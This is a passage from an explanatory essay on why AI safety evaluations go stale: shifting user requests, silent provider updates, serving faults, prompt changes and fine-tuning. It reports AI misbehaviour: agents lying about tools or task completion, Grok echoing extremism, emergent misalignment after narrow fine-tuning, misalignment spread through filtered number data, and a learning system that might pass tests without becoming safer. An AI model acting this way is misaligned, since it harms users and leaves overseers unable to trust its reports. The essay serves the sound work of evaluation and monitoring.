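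A rise in conversations about mental health could make pre-deployment evaluations less reliable if models behave differently in those conversations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a model's internal activity during long conversations in which another AI model played the user. During coding and writing, this activity stayed close to the pattern typical of a helpful assistant. It moved furthest from that pattern in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. These measurements are not failure rates, but they give a reason to expect failure rates to differ by topic. If they do, tests that consist mostly of coding tasks would be weak evidence of how a model behaves in a service whose users increasingly want emotional support.

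In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared how differences in prompts across time, user groups and regions affect model performance. Their prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to OpenAI's models. They fine-tuned small open models on prompts that differed from the test prompts in one of these respects. GPT-4o then judged whether each model or one trained on matching prompts gave the better answer.

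Models trained on older prompts lost 44% of these comparisons and won 37%, with the rest mostly ties. When the training prompts came from a different group of users or a different region, the models lost about 88% and won no more than 2%. Seegmiller and Preum's headline average loss rate of 73% combines all three kinds of change, so it greatly overstates the effect of time alone. However, the test of time was milder than the other two, because the up-to-date model was also trained on data from the earlier months, so the two models shared much of their training data.

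The study also shows that it is hard to judge the damage from the prompts alone. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of prompts are alike, sets from different user groups scored 0.61 on average and sets from different periods scored 0.54. The user groups were slightly more alike, yet a mismatch between them did far more harm than a mismatch between periods. An operator who monitors only how different the new requests look could flag a harmless change and miss a harmful one.

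These results concern the value of old training data rather than the reliability of an old evaluation. WildChat's users are also unusual: Hicke and Tomlinson found that these users most resemble Copilot's heaviest users and that many of the prompts appear to come from automated programs. The share of WildChat conversations asking for a piece of text rose from 22.8% to 55.3% by September 2024, a much larger change than on Copilot.

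### How test scores age

Thomas and colleagues measured how quickly an old test score loses its value as a forecast. They used what they call a lagged predictor, which takes a model's score on material from one date as the forecast of its score on later material:

error at lag Δ = |score on material from time t − score on material from time t − Δ|

If a model correctly classifies 70% of patents from 2020 and 66% of those from 2023, using the first score to predict the second gives an error of 4 percentage points at a lag of three years. This method does not account for any trend. At a lag of one period, it is the persistence forecast.

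Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models, six of them both with and without extended reasoning, on 12 datasets in which every item has a date. The tasks range from answering biomedical questions to rating the severity of software flaws, and the items date from 1999 to 2025. Ten of the datasets had enough items to compare months as well as years.

Errors grew steadily as the lag increased from one year to eight. They also grew almost in a straight line between 1 month and 48 months. Scores did not suddenly stop being useful at any age. On average, last month's score differed from this month's by 1.7 points, and last year's differed from this year's by 2.0.

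The largest forecast errors grew most over the 48 months, with the 90th-percentile error rising by 2.5 points. The main danger of relying on an old evaluation is therefore a large error on a particular model or task, which the average error can hide.

Much of the error at one month is probably chance. The dataset of legal precedents, for instance, has about 830 items per month. A model that always had an 80% chance of answering each item correctly would still score about 1.6 points higher or lower from one month to the next, because each month contains different items. The increase in error with lag is better evidence of ageing than the size of the error at any one lag.

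The increase was much larger on LiveCodeBench, a test that keeps adding new programming problems. The published results cover 28 models and 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Thomas and colleagues combined related models into 20 families and found that the average error rose from 8.2 points for one-month-old scores to 18.7 points for twelve-month-old scores.

Chance matters here too, because an average month has only 44 problems. For a model that solves half of them, luck in the choice of problems could produce an error of about 8 points at any lag. When the researchers checked this by cutting every month to 32 problems, the twelve-month error was still 8 points larger on average than the one-month error. Ageing therefore seems to add 8 to 10 points of error in a year, on top of a large error present from the start.

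Older programming problems may also have appeared in a model's training data, which would inflate its early scores. Thomas and colleagues found that the latest month's score predicts the next month's better than the average of all earlier months does. When they used only problems newer than each model's training data, the latest month's error was still 39% smaller, so memorised problems can't explain all of its advantage.

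An old ranking can also mislead. One of the 12 tasks is to sort scientific papers by subject from their titles. Ranking models by their average score over all earlier years would have favoured Llama-3.1-70B in each of the 11 years tested, although Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning performed best in 10 of them.

### Why the same model improves on one dataset and declines on another

Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, scored higher on later years in StreamingQA, a set of questions about news from 2007 to 2020. But both scored lower on later years in SCIDOCA, where the task is to fill in missing citations in scientific papers from 2012 to 2025. Thomas and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it may come from how they built the datasets.

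In StreamingQA, the models had to answer from memory, without the article or a search engine. The web grew between 2008 and 2019, so the training data probably contains more about an event in 2019 than one in 2008. SCIDOCA gives the models a paragraph from a scientific paper, with the citations removed, and a list of every usable paper that the source cites. Scientific papers now tend to have longer reference lists, so the models have more wrong options to choose from when the source is recent. They have also had less opportunity to see recent papers discussed elsewhere. A researcher could test whether the longer lists matter by offering the same number of options for every year.

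If this is right, more recent news questions were easier for these models and more recent citation questions were harder. The direction of the change depends on the task, so an evaluator can't just subtract a few points for each year that has passed.

Another experiment by Thomas and colleagues helps explain why recent material is usually the better guide. They trained small language models from scratch, each on web text from a single year, and tested them on text from other years. The models did best on neighbouring years and worse as the gap grew. Their performance fell more on text from later years than on text from earlier years, which matters because deployed models are trained on past text and serve users in the future.

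These experiments all measure how well models perform tasks, so they don't show whether a model's tendency to deceive or give dangerous advice becomes harder to predict at the same speed. The lag between dates in the material is also different from the time since a model's release. Three of the 12 datasets end in 2019 or 2020, before any of the 19 models existed, so an eight-year lag in those datasets might compare court decisions from 2011 with others from 2019. The results support a gradual loss of accuracy with a growing risk of large errors, but a buyer can't use them to predict how many points a model will be off a year after its release.

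Researchers had already studied ageing in smaller predictive models. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets, including records of flight delays and hospital waiting times. Quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations. Some models worked well for a year and then failed abruptly, while a different type stayed accurate on the same data. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, trained models on older data and tested them on newer data. With ordinary training, scores fell by anywhere from 4 points for satellite images to 18.5 points for school photographs, and no method they tried reliably prevented this. They chose datasets with substantial drops, so these figures don't represent typical ageing. The later work on language models shows that scores can also rise on newer material,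 and that errors grow gradually when averaged over many models and tasks. These averages may hide abrupt failures like those Vela and colleagues saw.

### Misbehaviour from week to week

OpenAI's records of real conversations provide more direct evidence of how models behave. Williams and colleagues found that the median kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week than between successive models. The largest changes, however, came with a new model.

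OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during those weeks, so some of the variation came from changes to the served system, not its users. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4 because the team had only two weeks of data for it.

The samples were also small for this purpose. About 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 were spread over seven and a half weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. A misbehaviour at about the model's median rate, 17 per 100,000 replies, would appear four or five times in a week's sample. Chance could easily produce two cases one week and eight the next. The result is a good reason to distrust a rate based on a single week, but it doesn't measure how quickly users' requests change.

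The GPT-5.4 forecasts better isolate the effect of changed requests. Their prefixes dated from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, so they were about 6 to 15 weeks old when the team measured real behaviour in March. Over that period, changed requests alone caused errors of up to a factor of about 2.5.

### Forecasting today's behaviour from conversations of 2023

WildChat allows a test over a much longer period. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, so they were between one and a half and three years old when OpenAI measured how its newer models behaved. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of them and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, they were right 63.9% of the time.

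The age of the WildChat data can't fully explain the larger error, because WildChat's users also differ from ChatGPT's. Two years of change in what people ask worsened the average forecast surprisingly little, unless other differences offset the effect.

Some forecasts were much worse than the average. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and report that 95% of the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If a forecast was 10 cases per 100,000, the real rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. This is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but it would not help a company decide whether a failure had become twice as common.

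Predictions were worst for six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other kinds. This is hard to reconcile with their average factor of 3.6 for all eight kinds of dishonesty and misconduct, which include these six. A few extreme misses may explain the difference, or the two figures may be different kinds of average.

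The pattern is still plausible because use has changed most in this area. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. The sample includes almost nothing like a long session in which a model searches the web, edits files and reports on its progress.

Old prompts can still reveal some new failures. GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often on WildChat prompts as it did with real users, even though the people who wrote those prompts had never used that model. Old prompts were enough to reveal this failure as long as the test gave the model its current tools. Detecting a failure that emerges only after hours of work would require records of similar sessions, which WildChat doesn't have.

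## When the provider changes the system behind the same name

A customer who sends the same requests every month can get different behaviour because the provider may have changed the system, and the customer often has no way of knowing. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclose about the models they serve to other companies' software. Seven published numerical safety results, but none of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one that had been tested.

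### Pinned and moving names

Software reaches a model through an endpoint, a named address where the provider serves it. A pinned name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, contains a date or version number and is supposed to refer to one fixed version. A moving name, or alias, refers to whichever version the provider currently recommends. Google, for example, states in its documentation that its alias "always points to the latest stable model". DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has replaced that model several times.

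All nine developers offered dated or numbered names, and five documented a name that customers could pin. Only two published which versions their aliases currently stood for. One person scored the developers, and a second checked the evidence. The counts cover only public information, so some developers may keep better records internally.

Even under a pinned name, a provider can alter much of what produces the answer:

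- **Weights.** The provider may train the model further, or replace it with a smaller model that imitates it. A pinned name is meant to rule this out.
- **System prompt.** A new standing instruction can change the tone, length or content of every answer.
- **Filters.** A stricter or looser filter changes which requests get through to the model and which answers get back to the user.
- **Numerical precision.** Storing the weights with fewer digits, known as quantization, makes a model cheaper to run and slightly changes its output.
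- **Hardware and serving software.** Different chips and programs carry out the same calculation with small differences, and sometimes with outright errors.
- **Routing.** The provider may send some requests to a different model or group of servers. None of the nine developers reports the route in its responses.

Customers sometimes set a model's temperature to zero to get repeatable answers, because the model then picks the most probable continuation each time. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this reduces random variation within one version but doesn't guarantee that the provider will still be serving that version next month.

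### Detecting a change from a single token

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to detect such changes from outside. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before choosing each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually 5 to 20 of them. Most alterations to a model affect all its weights, so they tend to shift these numbers even when the visible answer stays the same.

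The researchers sent each endpoint the single letter "x" once an hour and asked for one token in reply. They then compared 24 consecutive replies with the 24 that followed:

S = average, over all the tokens returned, of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

They had to use averages because the numbers vary even when nothing has changed. The same request can give slightly different results depending on which chip handles it and which other requests the server is processing.

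Suppose an endpoint returns only two tokens. The mean log probability of one falls from −0.2 to −0.5, and that of the other rises from −1.8 to −1.0. The differences are 0.3 and 0.8, so S, their average, is 0.55. In their monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. This change would not have counted, even though the probability of the more likely token fell from 82% to 61%. Such a strict rule avoids false alarms but misses smaller changes.

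The team also tried the method on 290 deliberately altered copies of five small open models. It gave an altered copy a higher score than an unaltered one about 92% of the time. The figure was 88% for a test based on 100 algebra questions and 67% for an earlier method that compares longer answers. Monitoring one endpoint hourly with the method would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the algebra test.

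Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025, though they did not monitor every endpoint the whole time. An endpoint-year is one endpoint monitored for a year, or twelve monitored for a month each.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
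| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Three others | 0.3 | 1 | 3.0 | 13 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

On average, each endpoint had one suspected change every 14 months, but the rate varied widely between providers. At the average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have shown about six changes, so it is unlikely to be luck that they showed none. The same model can also be less stable when another company sells it. The team detected a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, but none in the pinned version of GPT-4o that it monitored at OpenAI over roughly the same months.

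Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download. The published file never changes, but a company that hosts the model chooses the precision, software and hardware, and Abraham and Bucknall found that hosts disclose little about quantization. Evaluation results for the downloaded file may therefore not fully apply to a hosted copy, even from the start.

The counts can't be projected far ahead. The team observed the average endpoint for less than three months, and two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for one model, so there were at most 35 separate events. Neither Anthropic nor Google was among the ten providers. The method also needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM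 APIs* (2026) describes a later method that works from ordinary output. It looks for prompts at which two or more tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model can change which token it produces.

The method's main limitation is that it cannot show whether a model's behavior changed. A flagged endpoint might have new weights that make it give dangerous advice more often, or it might have moved to different chips with no effect a user would notice. In one case on Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

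The test can also miss a change. A new filter for questions about weapons, for example, would not affect the reply to "x". The lack of detected changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints is therefore evidence that their models and serving software were stable, but only weak evidence about how they handled difficult requests. The result doesn't cover the ChatGPT product.

### Measuring a change in behaviour

Finding out whether a model's behaviour has changed requires repeating a behavioural test. In the best-known early attempt, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. Many readers took this as proof that the models were getting worse.

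Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the tests did not separate behaviour from ability. One test counted a program as a failure if it would not run as returned, and the June version of GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code. Another tested whether the model could identify prime numbers but used only primes, so a model that switched from nearly always answering "yes" to nearly always answering "no" would seem to have lost a mathematical ability it may never have had. Chauvin and colleagues add that the study compared versions that OpenAI openly presented as different, so it was not evidence of a hidden change under one name.

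An answer may also change by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports Chen's team's finding that a single version gave a different answer to a repeated question 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Kaplan proposes running this kind of check, which he calls a null test, before interpreting any difference. The tester takes two separate samples from the same unchanged model and measures how much they differ. That difference is noise, so a later difference of the same size is no reason to think the provider has changed the model.

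He gives the example of a misbehaviour rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. If each figure came from 1,000 answers, the tester would have seen 4 cases and then 9, a gap that chance produces fairly often. With 10,000 answers each, the counts would be 40 and 90, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Many safety tests have only a few hundred questions, so they could miss a doubling of a rare behaviour.

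A large change in results can also come from something other than a change to the model. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment in which the pinned version gpt-4o-2024-08-06 evaluated AI agents that adapt themselves. The strength of the effect under study averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026. In June, the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The study concludes that only an unannounced update could explain this. But a fault in the researchers' own software could also produce an exact zero in every run, and neither OpenAI nor an independent monitor had confirmed a change. Hourly records of the endpoint's log probabilities could have helped determine whether the model had changed.

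### The ChatGPT-5 endpoint that reversed

The clearest published case of changed conduct comes from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026). In that study, Kimi K2, an open model, played a trusting user who can be led into delusional thinking. It began each conversation with one of 14 messages about subjects such as conspiracies or signs hidden in everyday noise, and the conversation continued for 20 exchanges. Graders checked each of the tested model's replies for four bad behaviours, including flattery and reinforcing a delusion, and four good ones, including pushing back and suggesting professional help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

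The team tested the endpoint gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025 and compared the results with conversations from mid-August. Bad behaviours had outweighed good ones by about ten to one in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-5 itself graded these replies. Two human graders, who scored only the October conversations, found a smaller advantage for good behaviour, about 2.6 to 1.

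Fourteen conversations per date is a small sample. The set-ups may also have differed in some detail, because Kirgis and colleagues took the August conversations from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark by one of the team's members. However, GPT-4o's endpoint gave roughly the same results on both dates, which makes a general difference in set-up a less likely explanation. A reversal this large is also hard to attribute to chance.

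OpenAI's documentation says that gpt-5-chat-latest "points to the GPT-5 snapshot currently used in ChatGPT", so OpenAI broke no promise by changing the model behind that name. The study doesn't show that pinned versions are unstable, and Kirgis and colleagues relied on a dated version of GPT-5 as their grader. They go too far when they conclude that safety testing is practically for naught because the deployed model may differ the next day. Their result does show that when the model behind a name can change, a test can be badly wrong after two months. In this case, the test made the model look much worse than it had become.

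The study also compared two endpoints with the ChatGPT website, where most people use these models. OpenAI offered the endpoints so that developers could evaluate the website's models. The table gives the human graders' average score per reply.

| Model | Bad behaviour, endpoint | Bad behaviour, website | Good behaviour, endpoint | Good behaviour, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | 0.29 | 2.39 |
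| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

For GPT-4o, a test through the endpoint would have overstated bad behaviour by about 70%. The website version suggested professional help 40 times as often as the endpoint version. The differences for GPT-5 were in the opposite direction and small enough to be due to chance. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell what caused the gaps, since the website may add its own system prompt, filters and routing. These gaps are present from the day of the test, like the error from OpenAI's simulated environment.

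### Serving faults

Providers also change their systems by accident. In August and September 2025, three faults at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse, and the company attributed the complaints to infrastructure alone. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them:

- A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of that model's requests.
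- A wrong setting on one type of chip corrupted the choice of tokens for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and for Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The routing error lasted from 5 August to 4 September and became more common in its last week, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it could still reach the right final answer and pass.

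Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. It announced this to users and reversed it on 7 April after they objected. On 26 March, it released an update meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made the program keep deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued working without the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, and removed it four days later.

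The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The deletion bug had gone undetected in code reviews, automated tests and use by the company's own staff. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the version customers had.

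None of the three changes affected the programming interface (API) that other software uses to reach the models. An outside tester who re-ran an old evaluation through the API in late March would have found nothing wrong, even though people using the same model through Claude Code were getting worse results. To predict how a product will behave, testers have to re-run the evaluation through that product.

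These incidents mostly concern the quality of Claude's work, but the amount of reasoning can also affect conduct. Kaplan trained a small model on harmful advice. Its answers looked almost unchanged when it could reason first, but were visibly worse when reasoning was switched off, even though the weights were the same. The result can't be applied directly to Claude because the model was small and the training unusually harmful. Still, it is a good reason to repeat safety tests when a provider lowers the default reasoning effort, even if the weights don't change.

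### Altered prompts

A change of instructions quickly altered the behaviour of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the version that replies to posts on the social network X. For a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI called the change unauthorised, as 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that the person responsible had bypassed its review process.

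xAI promised stricter reviews, a team to watch for incidents around the clock, and publication of its prompts so that outsiders could comment on each change, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. Less than two months later, another change produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. On 7 July, an update had brought back a set of old instructions. It remained live for 16 hours.

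This time, xAI removed and altered parts of the prompt to find out which lines were responsible. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company blamed three instructions, which were not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply like a human. xAI said that together they led Grok to copy the extremism of the posts it was answering. If the prompt was to blame and not the underlying model, as xAI said, a pre-release test of the weights alone could not have predicted the episode.

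The explanations of these incidents come from the companies responsible, which had reasons to describe the causes as narrow and already fixed. The dates are harder to dispute, because users saw the behaviour begin and end. The dates also show that an evaluation doesn't always become steadily less reliable. A prediction about Grok's behaviour could be reasonable on 6 July, wrong on 8 July and roughly right again a week later. Someone who compared only monthly averages might hardly notice the change, although most of the harm occurred in less than a day.

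### Memory and learning during use

In all of these cases, someone could in principle find out when the system changed. This is harder when a system changes through use.

Many products already have a memory that stores facts from earlier conversations and adds them to the model's input later. The weights stay the same, but the served system gradually becomes different for each user. Results from a test with an empty memory therefore apply better to a new user than to someone who has used the product for a year. Kirgis and colleagues could not measure the effect of memory because they used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which kept one conversation from influencing the next. They suspect that memory makes a chatbot more likely to reinforce delusions.

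With continual learning, a model's weights would change as people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change slightly each time a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Suppose CodeBot refuses a request to write attack software and the user replies that they are a security professional. Most people who say this may be telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies its users, it will learn to give way when they object. After thousands of such exchanges, it may refuse far less often than it did when the evaluators tested it, even though nobody has attacked it or released a new version.

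A harmful item in memory can be deleted once someone finds it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Continual learning would also alter the same weights that training adjusted to make the model refuse dangerous requests.

Continual learning had not reached the leading models at scale as of January 2026, according to the article, so the argument is a forecast. It also assumes that providers would let the weights change without testing them along the way. A provider could instead collect a day's updates, apply them to a copy of the model and test the copy before serving it, which would restore a sequence of separate versions.

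One safeguard the article suggests is a limit on how far a model may change from its tested state before it is automatically re-evaluated. Providers would then need a measure of change that reflects the model's behaviour. Log probabilities can be used to detect a single step of further training, but not to tell whether that step made the model less likely to refuse requests for attack software. Repeated behavioural tests measure this more directly, but a system that learns from every conversation may also learn from the tests and become better at passing them without becoming safer.

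## When a model is fine-tuned after it was tested

Customers, like providers, can change a model after its evaluation. They do this by fine-tuning it on examples of the answers they want. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft in the firm's style, and a clinic might do so to make it follow local guidelines. Even a recent published evaluation can be wrong about the fine-tuned copy as soon as the copy is made.

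Standard fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

loss = −[log p(answer₁ | request₁) + log p(answer₂ | request₂) + …]

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the customer's preferred answer. The sum includes only the customer's own examples. If they all concern contracts, a change that makes the model draft better contracts but refuse fewer dangerous requests counts as an improvement. Training can have such side effects because the same weights produce the answers on every subject. Many customers use LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, but the added weights also affect every answer.

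### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, first showed that this can happen with harmless training data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They also fine-tuned Llama on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for teaching models to discuss images. They then gave each fine-tuned model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 (most harmful), and the table gives the share graded 5.

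| Model | Training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

A customer who relied on the original GPT-3.5 Turbo's result would have underestimated the Alpaca copy's rate by a factor of almost six. For Llama the factor is about 50, but that ratio is very imprecise because the original model's 0.3% is a single answer out of 330.

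Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have lost some of what they learned in safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against it. Adding 250 examples of refusals to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples the rate was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

These are old models, but Kaplan saw the same effect in newer ones. After training on only correct medical advice, Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points. The rate fell by 31 points for Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers, when its reasoning was switched off. He used only 35 requests and had not planned this comparison, so the sizes of the drops are rough.

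### Emergent misalignment

Weaker refusals do harm mainly when somebody asks for something harmful. But in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When asked about other things, the models sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

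*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. This suggested that the effect depended on the intention implied by the examples as well as on the code.

The misalignment rate depended heavily on which questions the model was asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

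Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They gave each copy 240 unfinished sentences to complete, including one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down and shooting them after training on insecure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, and three others showed it in one. Larger models tended to be more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67), and the models that showed the effect consistently all had more than 200 billion parameters.

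Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of the training data. Their measure is the share of the possible increase that occurred:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 10% to 19%, for example, is a shift of 0.09 / 0.90 = 0.1. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Both extremes may be misleading. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on ability tests, which may account for some of its poor answers, and Qwen3.8's unusual design may have reduced LoRA's effect.

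Differences in training data explain part of the disagreement. After training on insecure code, the models that Domingues and colleagues tested, which had up to 70 billion parameters, gave almost no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein also found insecure code mostly harmless at that size, but all 12 models they tried became misaligned when trained on reckless medical advice. A customer therefore can't predict how a model will respond to a dataset from the model's size or its response to a different dataset.

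A single misalignment rate can also obscure changes in particular kinds of misbehaviour. Gemma-4-31B's average shift was only 0.079, but its shift for deception was 0.425. Among pairs of copies with identical rates on Betley's questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of misbehaviour.

### Training data that looks clean

Some datasets with no malicious content have similar effects. *Position* (2026), which argues that research of this kind needs stronger evidence, reports that 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on unusual aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological content. These rates are about the same as in an earlier experiment with bad code.

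Inspecting fine-tuning data may not reveal that it can make a model misaligned. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned.

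How much this matters for ordinary customers is less clear. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that the effect depends strongly on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and argues that it is more brittle than earlier work implied. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites another objection, that researchers train on narrow data alone, whereas real training mixes many kinds of data. Both are good reasons not to apply the published rates to a particular customer's copy. But an effect that depends on small details of the data is harder to predict, which strengthens the case for testing the copy itself.

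### Why narrow training spreads

OpenAI researchers proposed an influential explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They began by reproducing the effect with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When somebody needed money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

They then compared the model's internal activity before and after training, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature that grew stronger responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it artificially made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on,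 and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, so the model behaves badly on other subjects too.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

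*Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a different explanation, that fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, because models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, but the same pattern would appear if those models were simply more sensitive to any fine-tuning. The loss of safety training is compatible with the earlier explanation, since weaker safety training could make the bad characters more likely to appear.

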